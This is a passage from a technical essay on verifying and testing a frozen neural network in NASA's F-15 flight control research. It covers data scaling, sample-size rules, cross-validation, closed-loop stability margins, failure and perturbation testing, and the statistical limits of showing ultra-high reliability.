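x′ = (x − mean) / standard deviation

The first puts every value between 0 and 1, and the second gives the variable a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If engineers simply divide the CZ2 targets by their range of 0.0144, the zero network's sum of squared errors rises from 0.000225 to about 1.08, more than a thousand times the threshold, so training continues.

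Inputs need scaling for a different reason. Altitude in feet runs to tens of thousands, while the Mach number is around 1 and an angle in radians may be smaller still. Suppose a hidden unit starts with a weight of 0.01 on altitude. Altitude then contributes 50 to the unit's total at 5,000 feet and 500 at 50,000 feet. The computer stores the tanh of either number as 1, so the unit gives the same output at both altitudes. The slope there is practically zero and doesn't indicate which way to move the weight. The Mach number barely affects the total.

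Schumann's clearest example is a network with one hidden unit, y = v tanh(wx), trained to learn the function y = x. Near zero, tanh(wx) is almost equal to wx, so the network approximates y = x when w is very small and v is 1/w. The error is then about w²x³/3. To keep it below 0.001 for every x between −1 and 1, w has to be about 0.055 and v about 18. For x between −100 and 100, w has to be about 0.000055 and v about 18,000. Training that starts with both weights near 1 has to decrease w and increase v by very different amounts. Schumann found that training on the wider interval was extremely slow, if it finished at all. Dividing x and y by 100 turns the second problem into the first, apart from the size of the permitted error.

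How much harm bad scaling does depends on the training method. Changing an input's units changes the direction of steepest descent, but Newton's method adjusts for the change automatically. The Levenberg–Marquardt method used for the F-15 network starts out close to steepest descent, so bad scaling can affect its early steps.

The scaling constants, including the smallest value and the range, also need to be verified, because they have to go into the aircraft with the weights. If the flight software scales altitude by a different constant from the one used in training, it will send the network the wrong input, even if every weight is correct. Mackall and colleagues asked engineers to check that scaling had not itself produced a false pass, and that inputs and outputs were properly scaled wherever the network connected to another system.

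### How many training examples

According to Mackall and colleagues, the number of training examples N should be at least W/e, where W is the number of weights and e is the permitted error. An error of 1 percent therefore needs 100 examples per weight. (The inequality sign is reversed in the report's formula, but the worked example makes the meaning clear.) A network with four inputs and ten hidden units has 61 weights, so it would need 6,100 examples for 1 percent error and 1,220 for 5 percent. At 5 percent, the smallest F-15 training set, with about 500 records, would support 25 weights, or roughly five hidden units with three inputs.

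The rule comes from work on a different kind of problem. Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, studied networks that sort inputs into two classes, using units that switch abruptly between −1 and +1. In their work, the error ε is the share of future cases that the network puts in the wrong class. Their proof is more careful than this, but the core of it runs roughly as follows:

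1. A network that is wrong on more than a share ε of all cases can still get m random examples right by luck. The chance is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, or about e^(−εm), where e is the base of natural logarithms.
2. Training chooses among many possible networks, so any one of them might be the lucky one. On m examples, a network with W weights and N units can sort the inputs in at most (Nem/W)^W different ways.
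3. The chance that some bad network looks good is therefore at most about (Nem/W)^W × e^(−εm).
4. This becomes small once εm is larger than W times a logarithm, so m has to be somewhat larger than W/ε.

The exact version requires m to be at least (32W/ε) ln(32N/ε), and the network must misclassify no more than a fraction ε/2 of the training examples. A network with 61 weights, 11 units and an error of 1 percent would then need about two million examples instead of 6,100. Baum and Haussler considered the factor of 32 an overestimate. Dropping the constants and the logarithm leaves W/ε. They noted that Bernard Widrow, a pioneer of neural networks, used the same rule of thumb, which gives ten examples per weight for 90 percent accuracy, and they thought it worked fairly well in practice. They also proved that with fewer examples than some constant times W/ε, any training method will sometimes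 fail on some distributions of data.

The theorem does not show that 100 examples per weight will keep an aerodynamic derivative within 1 percent, because it concerns the share of cases put in the wrong class, while the F-15 limits concerned the size of an error in a continuous number. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, a textbook that the NASA report cites, state that these bounds do not apply to networks with several continuous outputs. They add that networks with smooth units are more powerful than networks with switches, and that the relevant measure of complexity can grow as fast as W², which would be 3,721 for 61 weights. However, the bounds describe the worst possible data, and they report numerical tests in which average behaviour was often much better.

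The theorem also assumes that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as future cases. The F-15 records apparently came from a regular grid, and many of them were interpolations. An engineer could have made the rule look satisfied for any size of network by interpolating more finely, without taking new measurements of the aircraft. Training on the extra records would make the network follow the straight lines between the original points more closely, but it would add no information about how the aircraft behaves there.

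The rule is a sensible warning against training a large network on very little data, but a safety argument should not include its number.

### Cross-validation and learning curves

The F-15 engineers could generate as much test data as they wanted, but many projects have only a few hundred measurements, and any used for testing can't be used for training. Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, recommend *N-way cross-validation* for testing systems that learn. Engineers divide the data into N parts, often ten. They train on all but one part, test on the remaining one, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. The average of the N results is the estimated error.

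To compare two training methods, they shuffle the data and repeat the whole procedure ten times, which gives 100 results for each method. Any two of the training sets share most of their data, so these results are not independent. Menzies and Pecheur therefore advise using 10 degrees of freedom in the statistical test that compares the methods, instead of the 99 that 100 independent results would justify.

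Ten-fold cross-validation tests ten networks, but the frozen network on the aircraft is an eleventh, which engineers usually train afterwards on all the data. Cross-validation therefore measures how well the training procedure tends to work. The final training run may still get stuck in a poor local minimum, and cross-validation would not detect it, so an acceptance test has to use the exact weights that will be installed on the aircraft.

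A *learning curve* is a more direct way than a formula to judge how much data is enough. Engineers train on a small part of the data and test on the rest, then repeat with larger and larger parts and plot the accuracy. Menzies and Pecheur did this for six data sets, dividing each into 20 parts and repeating the experiment 20 times with the records in a different order. They used decision trees, which classify an example using a series of simple questions, but the method works for networks too. For two data sets, the results were still too erratic or too inaccurate even with all the available data, and for one of these, average accuracy stayed below 40 percent. For two others, accuracy rose and then levelled off. For the last two, it levelled off so early that much of the data was unnecessary.

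A flat curve means that more data *of the same kind* will not help much. For the F-15 it would have meant that the network had learned the table. Random cross-validation has the same limitation when neighbouring records are nearly identical. If the record at 7.5 degrees of sideslip is in the test set and those at 5 and 10 degrees are in the training set, the network only has to interpolate between them. Leaving out a whole block, such as all the data from one wind-tunnel campaign or one aircraft, is a harder and more informative test.

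Menzies and Pecheur give an example of how much worse a model's predictions can be on new data. Srinivasan and Fisher trained a decision tree to predict how much work a software project would take. On the training data, the tree's predictions had a correlation (R²) of 0.82 with the true figures. On data from another project, this fell to less than 0.25.

### Keeping the test data independent

Even a test set with entirely new inputs loses its value if engineers use it too often. Suppose that an inadequate network has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If a team trains 20 such networks and keeps any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent, assuming that their results are independent. Engineers can cause this without cheating, simply by looking at the test errors, changing the number of hidden units and trying again.

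In the F-15 specification, Mackall and colleagues report that some networks had large errors in training or testing, or grew too big, and that the team reduced the range of flight conditions to avoid the difficult regions. Restricting a network to conditions in which it works is sound engineering, but where test errors helped set the limits, a pass inside them is weaker evidence than a pass on fresh data. Mackall and colleagues also note that no data exists on which networks had the reduced range, so nobody could later check each network's limits.

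The usual remedy is to keep three data sets: one for training, one for choosing between designs, and one that engineers use only to test the final design. This was easy for the F-15 team because the simulation could produce a new set at any time.

Held-out testing is still the basic check on a trained network. With the F-15 network, anyone could verify that a sideslip of 3.5 degrees was not in the training table. Keeping test data apart from training data is harder for large language models, because developers train them on enormous amounts of internet text. If someone publishes a test with its answers, copies can end up in the next model's training data, and the model may then answer from memory. Developers can search the training text for the test questions, but a search for exact wording will miss a translation or a paraphrase. Test designers can instead keep their questions private or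 write new ones after training has ended.

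## Testing the network inside the control loop

A held-out test gives the network one input at a time and compares the output with a known answer. In flight, the controller uses that output to move the control surfaces, and the aircraft's response changes the angle of attack, the speed and the other inputs that the network receives next. An error in the output can therefore affect later inputs. Often the feedback masks the error, because a controller using slightly wrong derivatives from the network still corrects the aircraft's motion. In other cases the feedback amplifies the error until the aircraft oscillates.

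### How feedback can amplify an error

Take a much simpler controller than the F-15's. At each step it measures how far the nose is from the position the pilot has asked for, and it moves the stabilator far enough to remove 80 percent of the difference. To calculate the movement, it divides the change it needs by the derivative that describes the stabilator's effect. If the network returns half the true value of that derivative, the stabilator moves twice as far as it should and removes 160 percent of the difference, so the nose overshoots. An initial error of 1 degree then develops like this:

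| Network's value as a share of the true value | Share of the error removed at each step | Error after one, two and three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.2°, 0.04°, 0.008° |
| 1/2 | 160% | −0.6°, 0.36°, −0.22° |
| 1/3 | 240% | −1.4°, 1.96°, −2.74° |

With half the true value, the nose overshoots its target each time but eventually settles, while with a third, each swing is larger than the last. The boundary is a correction of 200 percent of the error, at which the error changes sign at each step but stays the same size. The *gain* of a control loop is the strength of its response to an error, and the *gain margin* is the factor by which the gain can rise before oscillations stop dying away. Here the normal correction is 80 percent of the error, so the gain margin is 200/80, or 2.5.

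Jacklin and colleagues describe the same failure in real controllers, whose commands "oscillate wildly" when the gains are too high. Gains that are too low make the response sluggish and can also make it unstable. According to NASA's history of the project, the test F-15's canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, could make the aircraft unstable. An unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of correction to keep flying straight.

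Delay reduces the gain margin. If the simple controller acts on a measurement one step old, the highest stable gain falls from 200 to 100 percent, and the gain margin of the 80 percent design falls from 2.5 to 1.25. If the measurement is two steps old, the highest stable gain is about 62 percent, so the 80 percent design is unstable even with a perfectly accurate network.

Engineers usually express such a lag in degrees of *phase*, where 360 degrees is one full cycle of oscillation. A correction that arrives half a cycle late pushes the aircraft in the direction it is already swinging. The *phase margin* is the extra lag that would make corrections arrive half a cycle late, measured at the frequency where a disturbance returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. If that frequency is one cycle per second and the phase margin is 45 degrees, the loop can tolerate another 45/360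 of a second, or 0.125 seconds, of lag.

Mackall and colleagues wanted tests to show that the phase and gain margins met military specifications, which were typically 45 degrees of phase and 6 decibels of gain (a factor of two).

The network's own accuracy limits could not guarantee this. Suppose a control derivative varies from 0.002 to 0.014 across flight conditions. The F-15's maximum allowed error, 15 percent of that range, is then 0.0018. An error of that size is probably harmless if the true value is 0.014, since it is only 13 percent. But if the true value is 0.002, the network could return 0.0002 and pass, and the simple controller would then move the surface ten times too far. Mackall and colleagues suggest that engineers can instead measure how sensitive the aircraft is to changes in the controller's gains and derive the network's maximum error from the result.

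### From a workstation to the aircraft

Mackall and colleagues list four test beds, in order of increasing realism. The cheapest is a *batch simulation* on an ordinary workstation, where software models everything, including the aerodynamics, engines and flight computers. Engineers can run large numbers of scripted manoeuvres and repeat them all after every change to the software. These runs can reveal a badly chosen gain or an unstable flight condition, but not a fault in the flight computer, because no real one is used.

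Jacklin and colleagues divide workstation simulation into linear and nonlinear. Engineers usually calculate gain and phase margins with linear models, in which the aircraft's response is proportional to the control input. But a linear model cannot represent a rudder stuck to one side, which pushes the aircraft constantly whatever the pilot does. Testing such a failure requires a nonlinear simulation, which needs a faster computer and much more work on the model.

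The next step is a simulator that has a cockpit, some of the flight processors and the data buses that connect them, but models the flight control system in software. Pilots can fly it, so it can expose a confusing display or an awkward mode change. It has to run in real time, which limits the number of tests.

*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing uses a more expensive simulator that contains the actual flight control computers, with all their redundant channels. Engineers used it to check every connection to the flight hardware, measure timing, and test the effects of failures. Jacklin and colleagues consider the real flight computer particularly important because computers differ in their numerical routines and in how they handle errors such as division by zero.

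*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, describes this kind of comparison for a later network on the same aircraft, one that learned in flight. Engineers ran the same inputs through the original Simulink model, then through the C code generated from it, and finally on the flight processor. The last set of results never matched exactly because the aircraft's data bus carried 16-bit versions of 64-bit numbers, so the engineers had to decide how large a difference they would accept.

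The most realistic test bed is the aircraft itself, which Mackall and colleagues call the "ultimate simulator". Engineers can connect it to the simulation while it is on the ground, or they can use an "iron bird", a rig with real actuators and flight wiring. Either one adds sensor noise and some of the structure's effects on the controls. Mackall and colleagues' rule for saving money was to use the least realistic test bed as much as possible and to test thoroughly on each one before moving to a more realistic one.

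Every test bed on the ground takes its aerodynamics from a model, even if its computers and actuators are real, so the aerodynamics can be tested only in flight. If the model shares an error with the network's training data, such as modeling the wrong engine nozzles, even the most expensive simulator will not reveal it.

### Broken sensors, late results and pilots

In *failure-modes testing*, engineers deliberately break parts of the system to see how the rest responds. Mackall and colleagues rank it among the most challenging kinds of test because there are so many types and combinations of failure. They wanted the frozen network to be tested for the failure of every input, because it cannot recognise a bad one. If the angle-of-attack reading sticks at 8 degrees, the network keeps returning derivatives for 8 degrees while the aircraft pitches up to 15. The software that limits inputs to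 their permitted ranges does not catch this fault, because 8 degrees is a permitted value.

They also asked for tests of "tolerance" failures, in which a sensor still works but its error is as large as its specification allows. The sample specification applies these to the sensors that had only one or two channels. The sideslip sensor had one, while the angle-of-attack probes and the two air-pressure measurements had two each. With three channels, a computer can outvote a faulty one. With two, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which channel is right, and with one it has nothing to compare.

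Failure tests can also expose weaknesses in the safeguards around a network. Larson and colleagues worried about a "hardover", in which a faulty network suddenly commands a control surface to move as far as it can and holds it there. Their network ran on a single processor with no backup, so a monitor in the flight computers returned the aircraft to its conventional controls if the aircraft exceeded certain limits. When the engineers simulated a hardover in pitch, the monitor disengaged the network at 6 g, as intended, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In roll, the sideways acceleration never reached the limit, so the monitor did not act.

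No test of the monitor alone would have revealed this, because the monitor met its requirements. The engineers added a different safeguard, which limited how far and how fast the network's commands could drift in one direction, and the peak fell to about 2.3 g. To check the loads on the airframe, they repeated each simulated manoeuvre with the hardover starting half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre needed 40 runs. Without the new safeguard, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 percent of the design limit in one case.

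Timing tests checked whether the computer could finish its work on time in the worst case, and whether it degraded gracefully if it could not. The frozen network ran about 40 times a second, so each run had to finish within 25 milliseconds. A late result was not necessarily dangerous, because the controller could briefly continue with slightly old derivatives. An overloaded computer caused a more serious problem if it delayed the commands to the control surfaces, because that delay directly reduced the phase margin. Mackall and colleagues wanted engineers to measure the spare processor time and, if the network communicated over a data bus, to repeat the timing tests with the whole system running as in flight.

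The pilot adds another feedback loop. Gupta and colleagues explain that long delays can cause *pilot-induced oscillation*, in which the pilot's corrections arrive too late and make the swings worse. A controller that is stable without pilot input can therefore be unstable when a pilot tries to hold the nose on a target. Pilots usually rate an aircraft on the Cooper–Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control), where 1 to 3 is satisfactory and 4 to 6 is acceptable. Military specifications also define three levels of handling quality and require Level 1, the best, throughout the normal range of operation.

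Scripted stick movements are a poor substitute for a pilot's. In a few of the simulations by Larson and colleagues, the new safeguard disengaged the network too early during a scripted manoeuvre. The early disengagements stopped when the engineers replaced the script with a human pilot's recorded stick movements, which had compensated for the aircraft's reduced stability.

### The perturbation study

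The sample specification for the frozen network includes a more systematic closed-loop test. Engineers were to choose two flight conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet, and add small errors to the network's eight inputs:

| Input | Largest error | Step | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | ±2° | 0.25° | 17 |
| Sideslip | ±2° | 0.25° | 17 |
| Mach number | ±0.04 | 0.005 | 17 |
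| Altitude | ±500 ft | 125 ft | 9 |
| Stabilator, canard, rudder and aileron positions | ±4° each | 0.5° | 17 each |

Mackall and colleagues do not explain how to combine these errors, but there are too many combinations to test them all. Seven inputs have 17 error settings each and altitude has nine, counting zero error as a setting. For each flight condition, varying one input at a time takes 7 × 16 + 8 = 120 runs, plus one with no errors, while trying every combination takes 17⁷ × 9 = 3,693,048,057 runs. If each run simulated ten seconds of flight, the full set would simulate about 1,170 years of flying.

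The network alone would have been far easier to cover. Each of the small networks inside it took at most five inputs, so testing 17 values per input would have required at most 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, evaluations per network, which a workstation could run quickly. The number of tests becomes unmanageable only in the closed loop, where all eight inputs affect the aircraft together and each test is a simulated flight.

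One-at-a-time testing misses *interactions*, faults that appear only when two or more errors occur together. Suppose the loop has a gain margin of 2, and a certain error in angle of attack multiplies the gain by 1.5, as does a certain error in stabilator position. Each error passes when tested alone, but together they multiply the gain by 2.25, and the aircraft oscillates. A single faulty sensor can cause such a combination by disturbing several inputs. Flight computers calculate both altitude and Mach number from the static air pressure, so an error in that measurement changes both. The tolerance tests on the pressure sensors would have covered this pair.

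There is a compromise between 121 runs and 3.7 billion. Number the inputs from 1 to 8 and the settings from 0 to 16. For every choice of two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 16, make one run in which input j has the setting

(a + b × j) mod 17

where "mod 17" means the remainder after division by 17. This takes 17 × 17 = 289 runs. Because 17 is a prime number, any two inputs go through every pair of their settings exactly once. (Altitude has fewer settings, so some of them appear more often.) Adding a term c × j² covers every combination of three inputs in 17³ = 4,913 runs. Either design would have found the fault in the example, provided that errors in the other inputs did not happen to cancel it. A fault that needs four particular errors at once could still escape both.

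A more obvious gap was that the study included no flight conditions near the speed of sound, where the network needed to be most accurate. Even with errors of up to 0.04 in Mach number, it covered only Mach 0.60 to 0.68 and Mach 1.31 to 1.39.

A separate part of the study altered the derivatives themselves. Engineers were to test three of them at double and half their values, apparently the effects of angle of attack and stabilator position on pitching moment, and of sideslip on yawing moment. In the simple controller described earlier, halving the stabilator derivative doubles the gain, so this test resembles a check for a gain margin of two. The changes were much larger than the errors the network was supposed to make over most of its range, but they covered only three of the 26 derivatives.

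To pass, the aircraft had to keep acceptable flying qualities in every case, with its gain and phase margins within limits. This criterion is better than agreement with a table because it concerns the aircraft's behavior. It also removes part of the oracle problem, since testers can see that an aircraft is oscillating without knowing the correct output for each input. However, a failed run does not identify the faulty component.

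### What the flights showed

The frozen network first flew in 1996. NASA's history describes five flights with early versions, then flights with improved networks whose outputs came within 1 percent of the desired values. The aircraft only recorded the network's outputs, so these flights could share time with other experiments but could not test the network inside the control loop.

The controller first received the network's derivatives in flight in March and April 1999. According to FlightGlobal, the flights covered altitudes from 16,000 to 34,000 feet and speeds from Mach 0.6 to 1.2. That is roughly a sixth of the speed-altitude area in the network's specification, but it includes the speed of sound, which the perturbation study had left out. The manoeuvres were simple, such as pushing the stick one way and then the other in pitch and roll.

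FlightGlobal also reported that the software could "relearn" to fly the aircraft six times a second. The magazine probably meant the controller, which repeatedly recalculated its gains from the network's derivatives, because the network itself was frozen and could not relearn.

*Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* lists Level 1 handling qualities among the achievements of these flights and says the engineers could change how the aircraft handled by giving the controller new targets. The same frozen network was still supplying the controller in the 2003 flights, but Williams-Hayes found from their data that the aircraft's pitch response at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet was Level 2 by standard formulas. In simulations that gave the controller the corrected derivatives, the response improved to Level 1, and the predicted Cooper–Harper rating improved by more than two points.

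Both accounts could be right, because Williams-Hayes examined only pitch and one flight condition. But for pitch, the later analysis is more convincing, because its findings fit the pilots' complaints in 1999 and the nozzle mistake explains them.

Williams-Hayes also ran the simulation without the corrections and got nearly the same Level 2 result as in flight. The simulated aircraft seems to have had the right nozzles by then. A closed-loop simulation could therefore have exposed the mistake before flight if its aerodynamics had been independent of the network's training data.

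The error in the derivative for angle of attack was more than 50 percent, about the size of the changes in the perturbation study. The 1999 flights were in effect an unplanned perturbation test on a real aircraft, and the outcome was roughly what an engineer would expect from a system that had passed the planned test. The aircraft remained stable and the pilots could fly it, but it handled less well than it should have.

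### Automated search for failures

In the perturbation study, the engineers chose all their tests in advance. A program can instead choose each new test based on earlier results, concentrating on conditions where the aircraft nearly fails. Jacklin and colleagues describe two such tools, ANCT and RASCLE, that NASA was developing for its learning controllers. ANCT could run every combination of a set of parameters or sample them at random, score each run against the engineer's criteria, and use a genetic algorithm to look for runs that scored worse. RASCLE estimated the direction in which stability was falling fastest and moved its next tests that way, to find unstable regions in as few runs as possible.

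In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) tested a research model of the F-15's online-learning controller from 2001. They varied 11 controller settings, with five ranges of values for each. Testing every combination would have taken 5¹¹ (about 49 million) runs. They used 487, chosen so that every combination of ranges for any three settings occurred at least once. Each run simulated ten seconds of flight.

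Slightly over half of the runs failed, because the software produced "not a number", the code for a calculation with no valid result. Varying one setting at a time would probably have found such common failures too, but the larger design gave the researchers enough data to look for a pattern. Using a learning program, they found that more than 90 percent of runs failed when one of the roll gains was between 0.54 and 0.60. The gain's normal value was 0.5, and at lower values about half the runs failed. When the researchers removed the neural networks, these failures disappeared.

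Black-box testing could not identify the cause of the failure, so the researchers recorded the inputs to the roll network at the moment its output became invalid and gave them to a model checker. It traced the failure to an exponential function whose input had no upper limit, and adding a limit fixed the problem. The model checker had earlier run out of memory on the complete simulation, so it needed the inputs from the black-box tests to find the fault.

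Researchers now apply automated search to *policies*, which are neural networks that choose a sequence of actions, such as steering a car or a robot. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, point out that most research on verifying neural networks examines one output at a time, as in classifying a picture, and so ignores how each decision affects the next. They selected 18 papers from 2018 to early 2023 that do consider sequences, more than half of them from 2022 or 2023.

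Several of these papers use genetic algorithms. The program starts with a set of scenarios, runs the policy in each one and scores how close it came to a failure. It keeps the most promising scenarios, combines and alters them to make new ones, and repeats until it runs out of time. A 2018 paper by Ghosh and colleagues, which the review covers, uses Bayesian optimisation instead. Their program builds a statistical model of how the environment affects safety, then simulates the environment in which the model predicts the worst result. Both the policy and the simulator can be black boxes.

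Such a search can find rare interactions that a fixed grid would miss, a clear improvement on 120 runs chosen in advance. It still depends on an accurate simulator and a definition of failure. Because the program seeks out bad conditions, the share of its runs that fail does not show how often the system would fail in service. Mazouni and colleagues also found that the papers differ widely in their goals and assumptions, so no single way to test a policy is accepted yet.

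The sequence of test beds has changed little. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested a controller that learns during flight, first in a desktop model, then as generated C code, then in a real-time simulation, then in the actual aircraft on the ground, and finally in the air on a Cessna Citation II business jet. They tested its ability to adapt by lowering the flaps and landing gear, which changes the aerodynamics in a known and reversible way, rather than by damaging the aircraft. They tested 11 of their 15 design requirements, leaving out the quality of the controller's response, its behaviour in turbulence, its tolerance of an engine failure, and the aircraft's handling qualities.

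## What a finite number of passed tests establishes

Suppose that the frozen network passes its acceptance test and the aircraft flies well in every simulated run. Sheldon and Mili proposed a single form for stating what any such result means:

P(S ≥ R | A) = p

S is the system, R is the specification, and S ≥ R means that the system satisfies the specification. A is the set of all the method's assumptions, and p is the probability that S ≥ R is true if A holds. A mathematical proof about a program gives p = 1, at least in principle, but A then includes the assumption that the real computer runs the program as described in the proof.

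Passed tests support two claims of this form. In the narrow claim, R covers only the inputs that the engineers tested. For a frozen feed-forward network, p is close to 1 because the network will return the same outputs for those inputs in flight. But Sheldon and Mili describe this specification as usually very small, and the F-15's sensors would almost never deliver a combination of speed, altitude and surface positions that exactly matched a test record. In the broad claim, R covers every condition in which the aircraft may use the network. Here p is below 1, and A also includes the assumption that the test data represent all those conditions, which Sheldon and Mili call "usually a doubtful proposition".

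They also give a rule for combining results. If a system meets one specification with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, and these events are statistically independent, it meets both with probability p₁p₂. If each of the F-15's 26 derivatives meets its specification with 99 percent probability, the rule gives a 77 percent probability that all 26 do. Independence is hard to defend here, because all 26 came from the same aerodynamic database. Without independence, the probability could be anywhere from 74 to 99 percent.

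### The zero-failure bound

Engineers can quantify the broad claim statistically if they choose their tests at random. An *operational profile* lists the probability that each input occurs in use. Suppose engineers draw n tests independently from this profile, and let q be the unknown probability that the system fails on an input drawn from it.

1. One test passes with probability 1 − q.
2. All n tests pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is about e^(−qn) when q is small.
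3. This falls to 5 percent when qn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3.

If q were larger than 3/n, the chance of n passes in a row would therefore be less than 5 percent. Engineers express this by saying that q is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 300 passes the limit is 1 percent, and after 3,000 it is 0.1 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

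The 95 percent describes how reliably the procedure rejects bad systems. It is not the probability that this system is good, which also depends on how plausible each value of q was before the tests. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the probability that the next m uses all succeed after n passes is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) has an example with 4,602 failure-free demands, a demand being one occasion on which the software has to act. The formula then gives 99 percent for the next 46 demands, 90 percent for the next 500, 82 percent for the next 1,000 and just over 50 percent for the next 4,602.

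The F-15's held-out records lay on a grid, and engineers chose the 121 perturbation runs for each flight condition. Neither set was drawn at random from an operational profile, so the 2.5 percent that the bound gives for n = 121 is meaningless. A grid also gives a rarely visited corner of the flight envelope the same weight as cruise conditions. If the network fails in 1 percent of the grid, and the aircraft spends 20 percent of its time in those conditions, the grid understates the failure rate by a factor of twenty.

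When a test fails and the fault is repaired, keeping the whole test record, including the failure, and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more conservative than discarding the record and restarting the count. Littlewood and Wright showed this in 1997, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* recounts. The result does not carry over directly to a neural network, because retraining can change the network's response to every input. The earlier passes then belong to a different function, so the count has to restart. The failure is still evidence about the training procedure, and engineers who discard it will be too optimistic about the next network.

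### One failure in a billion hours

The usual target for failures that could destroy a civil aircraft is no more than one per billion flight hours. By the zero-failure bound, showing this with 95 percent confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. That is about 340,000 years of continuous testing on one rig, or more than three centuries on a thousand rigs.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument for software in general. Their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Just waiting for the first failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy on test, 114,155 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. They thought such systems were usually too expensive to test more than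 ten copies.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, the *reliability growth model*. Engineers test a program, fix each bug they find, and extrapolate the falling failure rate to predict the repaired program's reliability. In one experiment they reanalysed, the chance of failure per input dropped from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target only after 23 bugs were removed. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last necessary bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

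Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year. They argued that if a system has run for a thousand hours without failing, and an engineer is confident that it will run for a billion, nearly all of that confidence must come from something other than the thousand hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

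### Redundancy, lower targets and prior evidence

One reply is to build several versions of the system. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program and a voter takes the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. At one run a second, the chance of failure in an hour is then about one in 100 million, and engineers need only about three million passed tests of each version.

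All of this depends on the versions failing independently. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, Butler and Finelli calculate, the hourly probability of failure could be as high as about 1 percent. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Testing cannot establish independence to the required degree, because engineers would have to measure the rate of joint failures, which is as small as the rate they could not measure in the first place. Three networks trained on the F-15's square-nozzle tables, for example, would all have been wrong in the same way, so a vote among them would not have caught the error.

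A second reply is to require less reliability from the software. Showing a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, or about four months on ten rigs. The F-15 project did a version of this by keeping the conventional control system as a fallback. It needed the fallback because, even if the 15 flights that ended in April 1999 had been random draws from all future flights, completing them without losing the aircraft would have shown only that the chance of a loss was below about 18 percent per flight. A fallback can justify a lower target, but the engineers must then show that the fallback will work when the network fails. Butler and Finelli saw only two options, to lower the requirement or to stop trying to measure reliability by experiment, and found neither appealing.

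The most promising reply, to my mind at least as a matter of logic, is prior evidence.

Engineers usually know things about a system besides its test results, such as how simple it is or what someone has proved about it. If that knowledge makes it plausible that the system has no faults, a run of passes can raise confidence quickly. But *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a run of passes may also occur because the tests are so alike that passing one means passing them all, or because the oracle fails to flag real failures.

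How much 1,000 passed tests establish depends heavily on what engineers could justify assuming beforehand. Suppose they see a 1 percent chance that the oracle is broken and passes everything, and otherwise regard every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 1,000 passes, the probability that the oracle is broken has risen to 91 percent, because a broken oracle always produces such a run, while a working one is likely to do so only if the system happens to be nearly perfect. Suppose instead that, if the oracle works, the system has an even chance of being faultless. The same 1,000 passes then leave the probability of a broken oracle at only 2 percent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* therefore calls for assessors to provide separate evidence that rules out the pessimistic explanations.

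### Random tests of the network alone

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to their conclusion. If a system receives few inputs in service and each test is quick, engineers can simulate a very long service life in a short time. With one input a day and 0.1 seconds per test, testing to their target would take 1.32 years. They set this case aside because real-time systems do not fit it. A frozen network with no memory comes closer when engineers test it apart from the aircraft, because a workstation can evaluate its equation thousands of times faster than the flight computer needs to.

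Zakrzewski (2004), in *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, worked out how many random tests this would take. Zakrzewski, who was at the aircraft equipment maker Goodrich, gives the full derivation in a patent application, *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets*. The network f replaces a known function φ, and it fails at any input where f − φ lies outside set limits. The existing method was to test every point on a grid. With 20 intervals per input, a network with five inputs needs about four million points and one with ten inputs needs 17 trillion. With 20 inputs, testing the grid would take more than 400 billion years at 20 million evaluations a second. The number of random tests does not grow in this way, because the zero-failure bound does not depend on the number of inputs.

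It can still be very large. Let ε be the failure probability that engineers want to rule out and δ the chance they accept of passing a network that bad. A general statistical formula, the Chernoff bound, requires about ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples. With both numbers at one in a billion, that is 10¹⁹ samples, or more than 300,000 years at a microsecond each. Zakrzewski saw that the general formula covers cases of no interest here, since a network that fails even one test is rejected anyway. With zero failures, the condition is

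(1 − ε)ᴹ ≤ δ

and the number of samples M drops to about ln(1/δ)/ε. That is 20 billion, which takes less than six hours.

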